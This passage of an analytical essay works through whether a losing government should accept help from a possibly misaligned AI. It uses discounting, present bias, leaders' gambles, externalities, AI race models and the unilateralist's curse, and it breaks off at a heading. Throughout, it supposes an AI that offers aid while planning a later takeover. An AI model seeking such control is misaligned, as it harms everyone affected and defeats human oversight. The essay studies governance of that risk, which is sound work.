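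| p | Break-even D | Delay that favours accepting, at 1% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2 years | 5 months |
| 0.56 | 0.86 | 15 years | 3 years |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 54 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 0.45 | 80 years | 16 years |

In the bottom row, the minister is certain the AI is misaligned. At 5% a year, he should still take its help if it would need sixteen years to act.

Using a single D in these formulas assumes that a takeover would come equally late whether he accepts or refuses. A system that he refuses has to break out by itself or wait for a successor, which probably takes longer. Suppose a takeover would come after three years if he accepts and after ten if he refuses. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the discounted loss is then 0.256 if he accepts and 0.227 if he refuses, so refusing is better by slightly more than it was with no discount. The engineers should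 estimate the two delays separately before anyone argues about the rate.

A later takeover also leaves people more free years first, which makes the loss smaller even without discounting. But the effect is slight. For example, if an AI's rule would otherwise last 300 years, a three-year delay removes 1% of the loss.

### Which reasons a faction can defend

Pure impatience is the hardest to settle, because philosophers and economists have never agreed about it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible. Climate change revived the argument. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of 0.1% a year, and its only justification for discounting at all was the chance that humanity might die out from some other cause. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%, which better matched how people save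 and invest. The minister's D takes about 150 years to fall to 0.86 at Stern's rate and ten years at Nordhaus's.

A person who is impatient about his own life harms mainly himself, but the minister would be impatient on behalf of other people, some of them children, who gain nothing from his preference for the present. He might defend a rate like Stern's. If the treasury suggests 5% because it uses that figure for roads and bridges, he should ask what the rate includes. Such rates usually include an allowance for extra money mattering less as people get richer. The losses in the worked example are already in units of utility, so that allowance does not apply to them.

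The chance that somebody averts the danger is a good reason to worry less about it, but it is a probability and so belongs in kA and kR. If the engineers think there is a 5% chance each year of finding a way to make the system safe, the chance that the danger survives three years is 0.857, which has nearly the same effect as the discount. They must then check that they have not already counted this chance, since their kA of 0.5 allowed for people taking back control. They should also estimate it separately for each option, because a government that has handed over its networks is less able to avert the danger. The danger may also grow over the three years, because the system may become more capable and the army may forget how to plan a convoy without it.

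A leader's expectation of being gone before the later danger arrives doesn't justify the faction in discounting it, because somebody will still be there to bear the loss. Present bias doesn't justify discounting it either, and is harder to notice.

### Present bias

Someone who prefers £100 today to £110 next month may well prefer £110 in thirteen months to £100 in twelve. Exponential discounting can't produce that pattern, because a month's delay always costs the same proportion. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, popularised a simple way of representing it, with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 for a different purpose. The weights on successive periods are

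1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

where β, which lies between 0 and 1 for a present-biased person, applies once to everything that isn't happening now. This is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. With the values in one of Laibson's illustrations, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Nearly all of the discounting happens between now and the next period.

As a result, people make plans and then fail to carry them out. Suppose the minister accepts the help and intends to take the system off the networks when the war ends in a year. Removing it will cause 10 units of disruption at once and prevent an expected 12 units the year after. With β at 0.75 and δ at 0.95, he values the disruption today at 7.1 and the benefit at 8.1, so he sincerely plans to remove the system. When the day comes, he values the disruption at 10 and the benefit at 8.6, and he leaves the system in place for another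 year. Without the bias, he would have valued the benefit at 11.4 and removed the system. "We can always remove it after the war" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, even if the AI does nothing to resist.

Laibson's consumers protect themselves with assets that are hard to sell in a hurry. Their illiquid savings take one period to turn into cash, so they can't spend them on impulse. The minister could use the same device by ordering now that the system's access lapses when the fighting stops, and that any extension takes effect only a month after the cabinet votes for it. (This guards against his own weakness. A system that has already taken over will not be troubled by an expiry date.)

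*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) estimated the size of this bias by pooling 86 studies and correcting for researchers' tendency to report the more striking results. The estimate of β was 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). When people chose whether to do tedious work now or later, the bias was stronger than for money but weaker than for real consumption. One likely reason the bias is weaker for money is that people need not spend it on the day they receive it, so being paid sooner doesn't necessarily mean enjoying it sooner.

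Present bias may differ less between money and other rewards than those figures suggest. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a reward between an earlier and a later date. The type of reward was again the main source of disagreement among studies, but correcting for selective reporting weakened its effect.

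The gap matters a good deal for the minister, whose break-even D is 0.86. The whole confidence interval for money lies above that, and the whole interval for other rewards lies below it, though only just. A cabinet that treated the takeover as people treat money would still refuse, at least if the takeover came within a year or so. One that treated it as people treat food or rest would accept however short the delay, as long as the takeover wasn't happening now. Neither kind of study involved anything like a war, since the subjects were dividing small rewards across their own next few weeks. Some experiments have found that people discount losses less steeply than gains, and large amounts less steeply than small ones, which suggests that the cabinet's β for a takeover is closer to 1. On the other hand, defeat is an immediate threat to a cabinet that can hear artillery, which could lower β,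 and if the defeat is also apparently certain, the certainty effect would apply too.

### Time horizons in international politics

Scholars of international relations often explain states' behaviour by how far ahead their leaders look, but they have done less to find out how leaders actually weigh the present against the future. In *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, Streich and Levy (2007) complained that political scientists had mostly just borrowed the exponential discounting model, and described how real behaviour departs from it.

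In their 2012 article "International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons", Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport drew on construal level theory. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly, focusing on whether a goal is desirable, and about near events concretely, focusing on whether it is feasible. If the theory is right, the minister's problem goes beyond the size of D. He will see removing the AI in two years as a worthy aim, but he won't consider practical questions, such as who has the passwords, until the two years are up.

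Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* is the most developed account of states cooperating with a future threat. The theory of war that Goldstein applied to AI implies that a declining power should fight a rising one early, before the rising power is strong enough to break its promises. Edelstein found that declining powers cooperate with rising ones far more often than that theory predicts. Their leaders take the short-term gains, put off dealing with the long-term threat, and are reluctant to act while the other side's intentions are uncertain. His cases include the rise of Bismarck's Germany and of the United States.

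An improving AI is a rising power too, and the minister's cabinet would be doing what governments have often done with rising powers if it took the convoy plans and the air campaign now and left the AI's aims for later. That need not be a mistake. Britain made room for the United States, and doing so never led to a war between them. But Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a review of the book, points out that Edelstein gives no method for measuring a leader's time horizon. This makes the book less useful for prediction, because almost any decision to cooperate can be attributed to a short horizon after the event. In an interview in Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein left open whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to its current leader.

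In a dissertation on conflict decisions, Dvir (2021) argues that people's time horizons affect their decisions even before they weigh their options, by determining which options they consider. Dvir argues that people with short horizons evaluate fewer and less varied options. If so, a short horizon would lead the minister to overlook a settlement or limited help, either of which could be worth more than full acceptance.

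### Leaders who gamble to save themselves

Edelstein's unanswered question matters because a leader's interests can differ from the country's. The best-known result is *gambling for resurrection*, in which a leader continues a failing war because he would lose office if he stopped. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced it to citizens' lack of information. Citizens can't see what the leader knew when he decided to fight, so they have to judge him by the result. The threat of dismissal after a bad result deters reckless wars. Once a war is going badly, though, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue a fight that the citizens would end if they knew what he knows.

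Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders would gamble even if the citizens knew everything. In their model the outcome of a war is a number x from 0 to 1, and each of n people whose support the leader needs backs him with probability x. He keeps office if more than half do, which happens with probability

Φ(√n·(x − ½))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With n at 200 and a poor outcome of 0.4 in prospect, he has an 8% chance of survival. If he instead takes an even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6, which has the same average, his chance rises to 46%. A leader who expects 0.6 has a 92% chance and would cut it to 54% by gambling between 0.4 and 0.8. So the same man can be reckless when losing and cautious when winning without any change in his temperament. The citizens would be better off if they could promise not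 to punish him for a moderate defeat, but nobody would believe them.

Their case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. Germany's leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they also believed that they would lose a long war and that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. Britain's leaders could reward the working class for its sacrifices by extending the vote, but Germany's were unwilling to share power, so they needed conquered land and reparations to hand out instead. There is good evidence that they feared for their position, but it is harder to show that this fear caused the decision, because a German leader with nothing personal at stake might also have gambled if he thought time favoured the enemy.

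Leaders often fear something worse than losing office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left office by the normal rules, for instance after an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those removed by coups and other irregular means. These figures cover all departures, not only those after a war. Goemans argues, however, that defeat makes a coup more attractive and easier to carry out, and he finds that international conflict markedly affects irregular removals but hardly affects regular ones. In an earlier book on the First World War, he used the same idea to argue that German and Russian leaders fought on when they knew they were losing because they expected severe punishment even for a moderate defeat, and a disastrous one could not make it much worse.

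The minister's personal loss has a similar cap. In the earlier table of leaders' and citizens' losses, defeat takes 0.9 of what he has to lose, so even an AI takeover can add at most 0.1.

| Whose loss | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The country (L = 0.2) | 0.296 | 0.272 |
| The minister (L = 0.9) | 0.346 | 0.831 |
| The minister, if he expects to die before any takeover (L = 0.9, D = 0) | 0.065 | 0.719 |

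A gamble that is slightly bad for the country is very good for a leader who otherwise faces prison. He doesn't have to be cynical to take it. His fear of prison will make the case for the AI's help persuasive to him, and he will probably present it to his colleagues in terms of the national interest.

### Lenin's train

Germany took a second gamble three months after the first, this time accepting help from someone whose aims it knew to be hostile. The tsar had fallen in March 1917, but Russia's new government kept fighting. Vladimir Lenin, the exiled leader of the Bolsheviks, wanted Russia out of the war but was stuck in Zurich, with Germany between him and Russia. The German Foreign Ministry arranged his passage, and the army's high command agreed. He left on 9 April, three days after the United States declared war on Germany, in a railway carriage that the Germans had promised to treat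 as foreign territory. A week later he was in Petrograd, then the Russian capital.

He openly wanted a revolution in Germany as well. In the terms of the worked example, German leaders faced a p close to 1 and were counting on a low kA.

Germany's gains came quickly. The Bolsheviks seized power in November, seven months after the journey, and signed an armistice in December. In March 1918 the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk took Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic provinces from Russia, along with about a third of its population. Germany moved about forty divisions to the west and attacked there on 21 March, before most of the American troops had arrived. Erich Ludendorff, who had largely run the German war effort, later defended the journey on military grounds, arguing that Russia had to fall.

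By the summer the western offensive had failed. In early November Germany expelled the Soviet ambassador for helping revolutionaries in Berlin, and within days a revolt begun by German sailors forced the Kaiser to abdicate. The Soviet government cancelled the treaty two days after the armistice. In 1945 the Soviet army took Berlin, and Moscow then dominated eastern Germany for more than four decades. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss 28 years away has a weight of only 0.24, so even a German official who had foreseen 1945 could have discounted most of it.

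The train was only one cause of all this. The Russian army was already falling apart, and the new government might have collapsed without Lenin. Leon Trotsky, who organised the seizure of power, got home that spring without German help, after British officials had held him in Canada for about a month and let him go. Hunger and defeat did far more than Soviet money to bring about the German revolution, and the Soviet army came to Berlin because Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union. Refusing Lenin passage would have lowered the danger, but nobody can now calculate by how much.

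The bargain would free a known number of divisions for the army to move west by spring, while the timing and size of the danger were unknown. The men who judged the bargain worthwhile also expected to lose everything if the war ended badly. Lenin's aims were much easier to judge than those of the minister's system, because he had published them.

### Checks on the minister's discount

The cabinet can start by asking whether the minister would still accept if the takeover were due next month, which sets D to 1. If his answer changes, his decision depends on the delay, and he should have to write down how long he expects the delay to be, what rate he is using and which of the four reasons justifies that rate. If he gives an answer such as "we will have fixed it by then", he should go back to the engineers for new values of kA and kR.

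People who will have to live with a takeover should also review the decision before it takes effect. In wartime that can't be a large group, but the cabinet could clear a few officials and officers in their thirties, show them the engineers' evidence and give them the power to send the plan back once. They are not neutral either, since the younger officers are the ones at the front, and they may want the help more than the minister does. Their advantage is that they stand to suffer from both dangers. (People in other countries would suffer from a takeover too, and the next section deals with their losses.)

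An offer of safety might remove the minister's private reason to gamble, which none of this does. Krcmaric, in *The Price of Justice*, argues that international prosecution has made this problem worse, because leaders guilty of atrocities who once would have fled abroad now cling to power and gamble for resurrection. He tests the claim using the 1998 arrest in London of Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet, the first of its kind. Safe exile for such leaders obviously sacrifices justice, but little is sacrificed when a minister has committed no crimes. If a neutral country guaranteed him and his family a home, his loss from defeat might be 0.2 instead of 0.9, the same as everyone else's, and he would have no more reason than they do to take the AI's offer.

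## How to count the people outside the faction

Even if the minister has the same stake in the decision as his 20 million citizens, an AI takeover would harm all 8 billion people in the world.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who have no say in it. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river keeps the profit while fishermen downstream lose their catch, so he dumps more than he would if he had to pay them. Making him pay would *internalise* the cost. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies likewise keep large private gains and leave society with much of the cost, including the risk of losing control of an AI. That risk is costly even if the catastrophe never happens, because people fear it and react to their fear.

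The minister's externality is far more lopsided than the factory owner's. Suppose defeat by a brutal enemy would take from each citizen half of what makes life worth living, so the faction's L is 0.5. We can count losses in whole lives, so that two people who each lose half add up to one. At p = 0.3, accepting the AI's help lowers the chance of defeat by 76 percentage points, which saves the country an expected 7.6 million lives. But it also raises the chance of takeover by 9 points, an expected loss of 720 million lives. The country bears 1.8 million of these, and the other 99.75% fall on the rest of the world, including neutral countries and the enemy's civilians.

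### Two answers from the same probabilities

Some outsiders would also benefit from the enemy's defeat. Suppose that if the enemy won here, it would go on to rule a tenth of humanity and do the same damage to each person. Then L for humanity as a whole is 0.05.

| | The faction (L = 0.5) | Humanity (L = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of accepting | 0.808 | 0.846 |
| Value of refusing | 0.517 | 0.898 |
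| Break-even p | None | 0.13 |

The faction should accept at any p, while humanity would want it to refuse whenever p is above about 0.13. Both use the same formula and probabilities, and they differ only in whose losses they count. Better evidence about the AI would end the disagreement only if it brought p below about 0.13, in which case both would favour accepting. If the enemy wanted only the minister's country, humanity's L would be 0.00125 and its break-even p about 0.003.

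### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a similar conflict between winning and safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

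A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. This is the minister's scale with e in place of L. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

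Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s·e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

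s = μ / (e·n)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (e·n − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would do so only if that were worth more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it is therefore Δ/e.

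The next table applies these results to a few cases.

| μ | Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity raises the risk, and a higher μ lowers it because cutting corners then matters less than skill. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

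The result on information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own or everyone's depends on the other numbers in the model. If they know only their own, a risky winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close behind, however capable both are.

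The risk of disaster depends heavily on e, the teams' enmity. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, and μ is 0.5. The risk is then 50% if e is the faction's 0.5, and zero if e is humanity's 0.05.

The race also hurts the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff when every team knows every capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team's average payoff is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both were fully safe. An outsider who values either team's success at 1 has an average payoff of 1/3 instead of 1, so he loses twice as much as each team does.

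### What later models changed

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The more *decisive* a race is, the more a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. In this model, knowing a rival's capability is safer than not knowing it, except in very decisive races. A state that sees it is far behind may give up, but one that sees it is close to its rival may take great risks.

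Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans learned the truth in 1961, when they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the claim that a state which wrongly thinks it is behind will race, though a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

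Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster, as it might if both sides tested their weapons. Both sides then choose less safety, because part of the benefit of each side's caution goes to the other. If the minister's enemy had a suspect AI of its own, both governments would have this reason to be less careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait and learn before they deploy a risky technology. A state that is behind usually waits until it catches up if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader, but takes the risk if it is capable and very hostile. The minister's government fits the second description fairly well, since it is losing a war and has help that could win it.

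Other studies leave out harm to outsiders. In the basic version of *To regulate or not* (2019), only the player who ignores safety bears the risk, although the main results hold when the harm spreads to others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, nobody outside each pair of players had anything at stake, so we can't infer from the players' choices how much risk people would impose on bystanders.

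### Why liability and compensation fail

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make the person who causes harm pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when that person can't pay in full. Suppose a company's plant has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000, and a precaution costing 5 would cut that chance to 0.4%. The precaution prevents an expected 6 in damage, so the company ought to take it. But if the company owns only 200, that is the most it can lose, and the precaution saves it only an expected 1.2. Because this is less than the precaution costs, the company doesn't take it.

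If the law makes the company pay for any accident, the precaution is worth its cost only if the company has assets of at least about 833. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it was careless, so taking the precaution frees it from all liability and the threshold falls to 500. Shavell (2005) adds that people who can't pay also engage in harmful activities too often. Requiring them to own a minimum amount first reduces this problem but has drawbacks.

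No such rule would work on the minister. Even if his government pledged everything its citizens have, that would cover only a four-hundredth of the harm from a takeover. The takeover would already have taken all of it, so a court would have nothing to collect, and an AI in permanent control would presumably not enforce the judgment. No one could compensate the victims either, because survivors would have no power to keep what they received.

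Insurance has the same limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses private insurance as a way for AI companies to compensate victims without first settling who in a long chain of suppliers was at fault. It adds that states or international bodies may have to step in, but that the strategic stakes give states an incentive to act alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on the judgments of 272 experts, lists regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules as possible ways to make those who create AI's costs bear them. The experts held AI developers and governing bodies, such as governments and regulators, primarily responsible for most risks. In the minister's case, the government that would have to enforce these rules is the one creating the risk.

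Tan is more optimistic about liability. In his race model, each player loses D in a catastrophe, and a private liability of 2D is enough to stop them from deploying when the expected result is a loss. He concedes that nobody could collect after an existential disaster. But he thinks the threat of liability would still deter players, because smaller accidents and existential ones come from the same alignment failure and a player can't know in advance which it will cause. This seems plausible for a company that expects to survive its mistakes, but a government with six weeks of shells left is unlikely to care much about a lawsuit.

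### Consultation, treaties and threats

Since paying afterwards is useless, outsiders have to influence the decision before the minister makes it. One way is consultation. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles under which a state planning a hazardous activity should notify and consult the states it might harm. But the articles are not a treaty, they give other states no veto, and they let a state withhold information vital to its security.

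The minister would object that consulting anyone might alert the enemy. Suppose a leak would raise the enemy's chance of winning after acceptance from 0.1 to 0.3. Accepting would then be worth 0.723 to the faction instead of 0.808, still far more than the 0.517 from refusing. A one-in-five chance of a leak would reduce the value of accepting by only 0.017. Secrecy is therefore a weak excuse for not consulting anyone if the faction has an L of 0.5. However, consultation might change nothing if the minister could ignore the answer.

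An offer from the neutral countries would be more useful. On the numbers above, accepting the AI's help saves an expected 5.8 million lives in the faction and loses about 421 million outside it, roughly seventy times as many. Outsiders could therefore give the faction far more than it would lose by refusing and still be better off. For instance, they could press the enemy into a settlement, which the faction should prefer to the AI's help if the terms are at most 28% as bad as defeat. They could also send the faction enough weapons to lower the enemy's chance of winning from 0.9 to about 0.28 if the faction refuses the AI's help. But each neutral country would prefer to leave this to the others, and a government that saw such an offer succeed might threaten to accept an AI's help just to get one.

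To make refusing the AI's help the better choice for the faction, neutral countries would need to threaten a punishment about two thirds as bad as defeat. Trade sanctions would hardly be enough. Neutral countries could threaten to destroy the data centre, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme, especially while their leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. The minister's country may have no nuclear weapons, which would make the threat more credible. But an attack might still come too late to stop a system that already had copies elsewhere.

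A treaty is easier to agree on before a war, when no state knows whether it will be the one tempted to accept the help. Suppose a state thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being in the minister's position and otherwise expects to be a bystander with no stake in the war. Being free to accept the help makes the faction better off by 0.29 and a bystander worse off by 0.09, so a treaty banning such help would make the state better off by about 0.05 on average. Any state that puts its chance of being the faction below about 24% should sign. But if it did become the faction, it would gain 0.29 by breaking the treaty.

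The treaty would therefore need either enforcement or some continuing benefit for those who keep it. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two states. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most states accept a similar exchange under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that North Korea, which had more enmity towards its rivals, developed nuclear weapons anyway. A country about to be occupied would probably have at least as strong a motive. Rendall and colleagues also warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any ban hard to police.

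Sharing safety research requires less of everyone. No state wants its rival to lose control of an AI, so neutral countries and even the enemy would have some interest in giving the minister's engineers better tools to inspect the system, though the engineers would want to check those tools for spyware first. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

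### The faction's reply

The minister can answer that he is responsible to his own people, who pay for the army and trusted him to defend them. On this view, he has no more right to sacrifice them for strangers than a lawyer has to sacrifice a client for the public good. Many moral philosophers accept *special duties* of this kind, which people owe to their families, clients or fellow citizens but not to everyone.

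Special duties justify giving citizens extra weight. In the worked example, with humanity's L at 0.05, accepting the AI's help is the better choice only if the minister counts each citizen's losses more than about 73 times as heavily as a foreigner's. If the enemy wanted only his country, that figure would rise to about 124.

Helping one's own people first is also different from endangering others to help them. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but not by taking the other child's food. By accepting, the minister raises a neutral citizen's risk of living under an AI takeover from 6% to 15%, which is closer to taking the food. He could reply that a country defending itself may sometimes harm bystanders. The laws of war permit attacks that are expected to kill some civilians, but not if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. An expected loss of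 720 million lives to save 7.6 million seems excessive on almost any reading.

He has a better argument if the enemy threatens much of the world. At p = 0.3, accepting still requires an L of at least 0.12. If each conquered person loses half of what makes life worth living, instead of the 20% assumed earlier, the enemy would have to rule nearly a quarter of humanity for L to be that high. That was a reasonable fear about Nazi Germany, but it isn't about most border wars. The minister should also count the enemy's civilians, who might gain from their government's victory or be glad to see it fall.

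Concern for outsiders can even be a reason to accept, if the minister believes the enemy would otherwise use a similar AI with less care. Tan calls the equivalent in his race model a *saviour premium*. If a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, deploying first is worth an extra 0.1 × D to it. If deployment costs 20 and D is 100, the premium lowers the value a safe AI must have for the player to race to deploy it from about 22 to about 11. If D rises to 200, this threshold falls to zero, so the player deploys even if the AI is worthless to it. A player that fears a catastrophe more therefore takes the risk sooner. The minister should ask for evidence that his side is more careful than the enemy, because the enemy's ministers may believe the reverse just as sincerely.

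## What changes when many factions judge the same AI

Suppose every government cared about all 8 billion people equally, so the conflict between the minister's country and the rest of the world disappeared. An AI takeover that no government wanted could still happen, because any one of them can let the AI in and some will misjudge it.

Suppose ten governments and armed groups, each losing a war, run copies of the minister's system, and each copy makes an offer like the one he received. With humanity's L at 0.05, a faction should refuse if p is above about 0.13. All the evidence together would support a p of 0.3, so every faction should refuse. But each sees only part of the evidence and has a 10% chance of putting p below 0.13 and accepting by mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one faction accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With five factions it is 41%, and with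 20 it is 88%, even though each faction's chance of error is still 10%.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model, a step has a true value V* for the common good, which may be negative. Each of N agents estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the probability that somebody takes a harmful step is

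1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then takes the harmful step 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as N grows, unless the errors can never be large enough to hide the harm. A good step fails to happen only if every agent underrates it enough to reject it, which occurs about six times in 10,000 with four agents and V* at +1.

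The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but in this model the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it gets further above the truth as the group grows. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Economists call the same effect in auctions the *winner's curse*, in which the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and pays too much.

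One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered Britain's bomb project. (Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls alerted the government separately in 1940, so Rotblat's silence might not have delayed the project for long.) Rotblat later left the American project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

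The curse differs from an ordinary externality because it comes from an honest mistake. A government that has misjudged p would refuse the AI's help if it had better evidence, but one that ignores strangers' losses would accept even if it knew p exactly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigns to protect AI systems that may deserve moral concern, treats the curse as a special kind of externality with more remedies, because the people involved want the same thing. The minister may have both problems if he overrates the AI and gives too little weight to foreigners' losses.

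Other factions' mistakes also affect his calculation. At p = 0.56, with L back at his country's 0.2, he should refuse only if kR is below 0.25. If five other factions would each accept a misaligned system with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one accepts is 41% instead of the 10% assumed earlier, and kR rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Accepting then looks better, at 0.704 against 0.667. But if the others may accept regardless of what he does, the danger counts in kA too, like the danger from a successor system. Refusing is then still slightly better.

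### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail because they can't find each other, the evidence is dangerous to share, or they still disagree afterwards.

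Agents can also correct their own estimates. An agent's decision matters only if nobody else would act, so he should judge the step's value on the assumption that his estimate is the highest. In the model, if true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. With four agents and V* at −1, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful step from 50% to 9%. It also means that about 6% of the time, nobody takes a step worth +1.

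*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that the reasoning behind this correction fails if every faction follows it. If the other factions follow their own judgment and all refuse, they must all have found the AI dangerous, so a faction with a good impression of it should refuse too. But if every faction reasons like that, they all refuse whatever they think, and their refusals provide no evidence about the AI. A faction with a good impression would then have reason to accept after all. The solution is for such a faction to accept only some of the time. The next table applies this solution to factions that judge correctly with probability 0.9, when accepting is as likely to be right as wrong and both mistakes are equally bad.

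| Factions | How often to accept on a good impression | Someone wrongly accepts if all follow their own judgment | If all accept only that often | If a majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 41% | 23% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 23% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 13% | 88% | 24% | Under 0.001% |

Rational caution therefore stops the danger from growing with the number of factions, but a vote does far better.

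In the third approach, agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents follow laws or customs that prevent unilateral action, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't vote, act only if they think a majority would be in favour. Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, but it wouldn't protect against that agent's mistakes.

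### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that record as a reason to reject the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, or that the curse may have offset an excessive respect for authority. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that centuries of gambles on science might amount to one large bet that happened to succeed. If so, a long record of successful gambles would be weak evidence about how the minister's own gamble will turn out.

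Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already prevent most of the damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful malaria drug should pass it on, because years of trials will follow. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. If the minister mistakenly grants the AI full access, no later trial will catch the error.

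### What people do in experiments

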